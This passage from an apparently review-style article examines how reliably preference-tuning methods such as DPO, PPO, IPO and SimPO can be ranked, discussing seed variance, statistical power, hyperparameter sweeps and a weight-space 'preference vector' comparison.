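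This is weak evidence that the variants are equally good. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so with five seeds and the corrected threshold, the test would reliably detect only an advantage of roughly seven points or more, not the one point that Li estimates. It would usually miss an improvement of three or four points, which a developer would welcome. The seed bug also affected some of these runs. Twelve of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses under all five seeds, although their reported accuracies differ between seeds, and the paper does not explain why. Li is the paper's only author but has released the code and raw outputs, so others can check the results.

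Gorbatovski and colleagues provide better support for the same conclusion because they tuned each loss. Their main sweeps covered at least six values of β and four learning rates per method, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also extended the comparison to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and to Qwen models with up to 14 billion. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. Losses that compare the two responses in a pair, as DPO, IPO and SimPO do, did better than losses that score each response separately, and this distinction mattered most.

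Rankings can stay the same across seeds when the differences between methods are large enough. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained several preference methods to describe limb movements, with three seeds on each of three models. Its own method led on the main measures in every run, but on one secondary measure the order of that method and IPO varied by seed. Sampling at test time adds noise even when the trained model stays the same. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled from DPO models in five rounds and reported standard deviations of about 0.9 points on GSM8K but 4 to 6 points on AMC23, a competition test, where a three-point lead could therefore easily be luck.

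### Does PPO change the model less predictably than DPO?

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared seeds using the models' weights instead of their answers. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary preference labels and another on the same pairs with every label swapped, then subtracted the second set of weights from the first to get a "preference vector". They repeated this with three seeds and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

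| Weights compared across seeds | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Change after training on helpfulness labels | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| Change after training on swapped helpfulness labels | 0.999 | 0.874 |
| Helpfulness preference vector | 0.999 | 0.257 |
| Harmlessness preference vector | 0.999 | 0.208 |

The first two rows show that each PPO model on its own changed in much the same way under every seed. The last two rows, which subtract the change under swapped labels from the change under ordinary labels, suggest that PPO is extremely unstable, which the experimenters attribute to its sensitivity to noise in the reward. The subtraction explains the contrast with the first two rows. Suppose that each PPO change consists of a part that is the same for both sets of labels, a part that reverses when the labels do, and random noise, all unrelated to one another. The helpfulness figures then imply that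 the shared part makes up about 88% of the squared length, the noise 10% and the reversing part 2%. Subtraction removes the shared part and leaves mostly noise. With DPO, the changes from ordinary and swapped labels point in largely opposite directions, so subtraction strengthens the signal.

PPO's large shared part may come from the training settings. Its learning rate was ten times DPO's, and its objective included an extra term with a weight of 16, which probably preserved the model's general language ability regardless of the labels. The near-perfect similarity for DPO may also be misleading. The paper does not state whether the order of the data changed with the seed, and a fault like the one Li found would make DPO runs almost identical. PPO runs would still vary because PPO samples new responses during training. Two models can also have different weights and give equally good answers,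 so these figures do not show that PPO's behaviour is less reliable.

### Comparisons at larger scale

These sweeps don't settle how online and offline methods rank at larger model sizes. The benchmark by Spangher and colleagues stopped at 2 billion parameters, and Li's online runs stopped at 1.5 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues reached 14 billion but tested only offline losses. The larger matched comparisons of PPO and DPO, by Ivison and colleagues and by Xu, Fu and colleagues, date from 2024 and cover only code and iterated DPO above 13 billion parameters.
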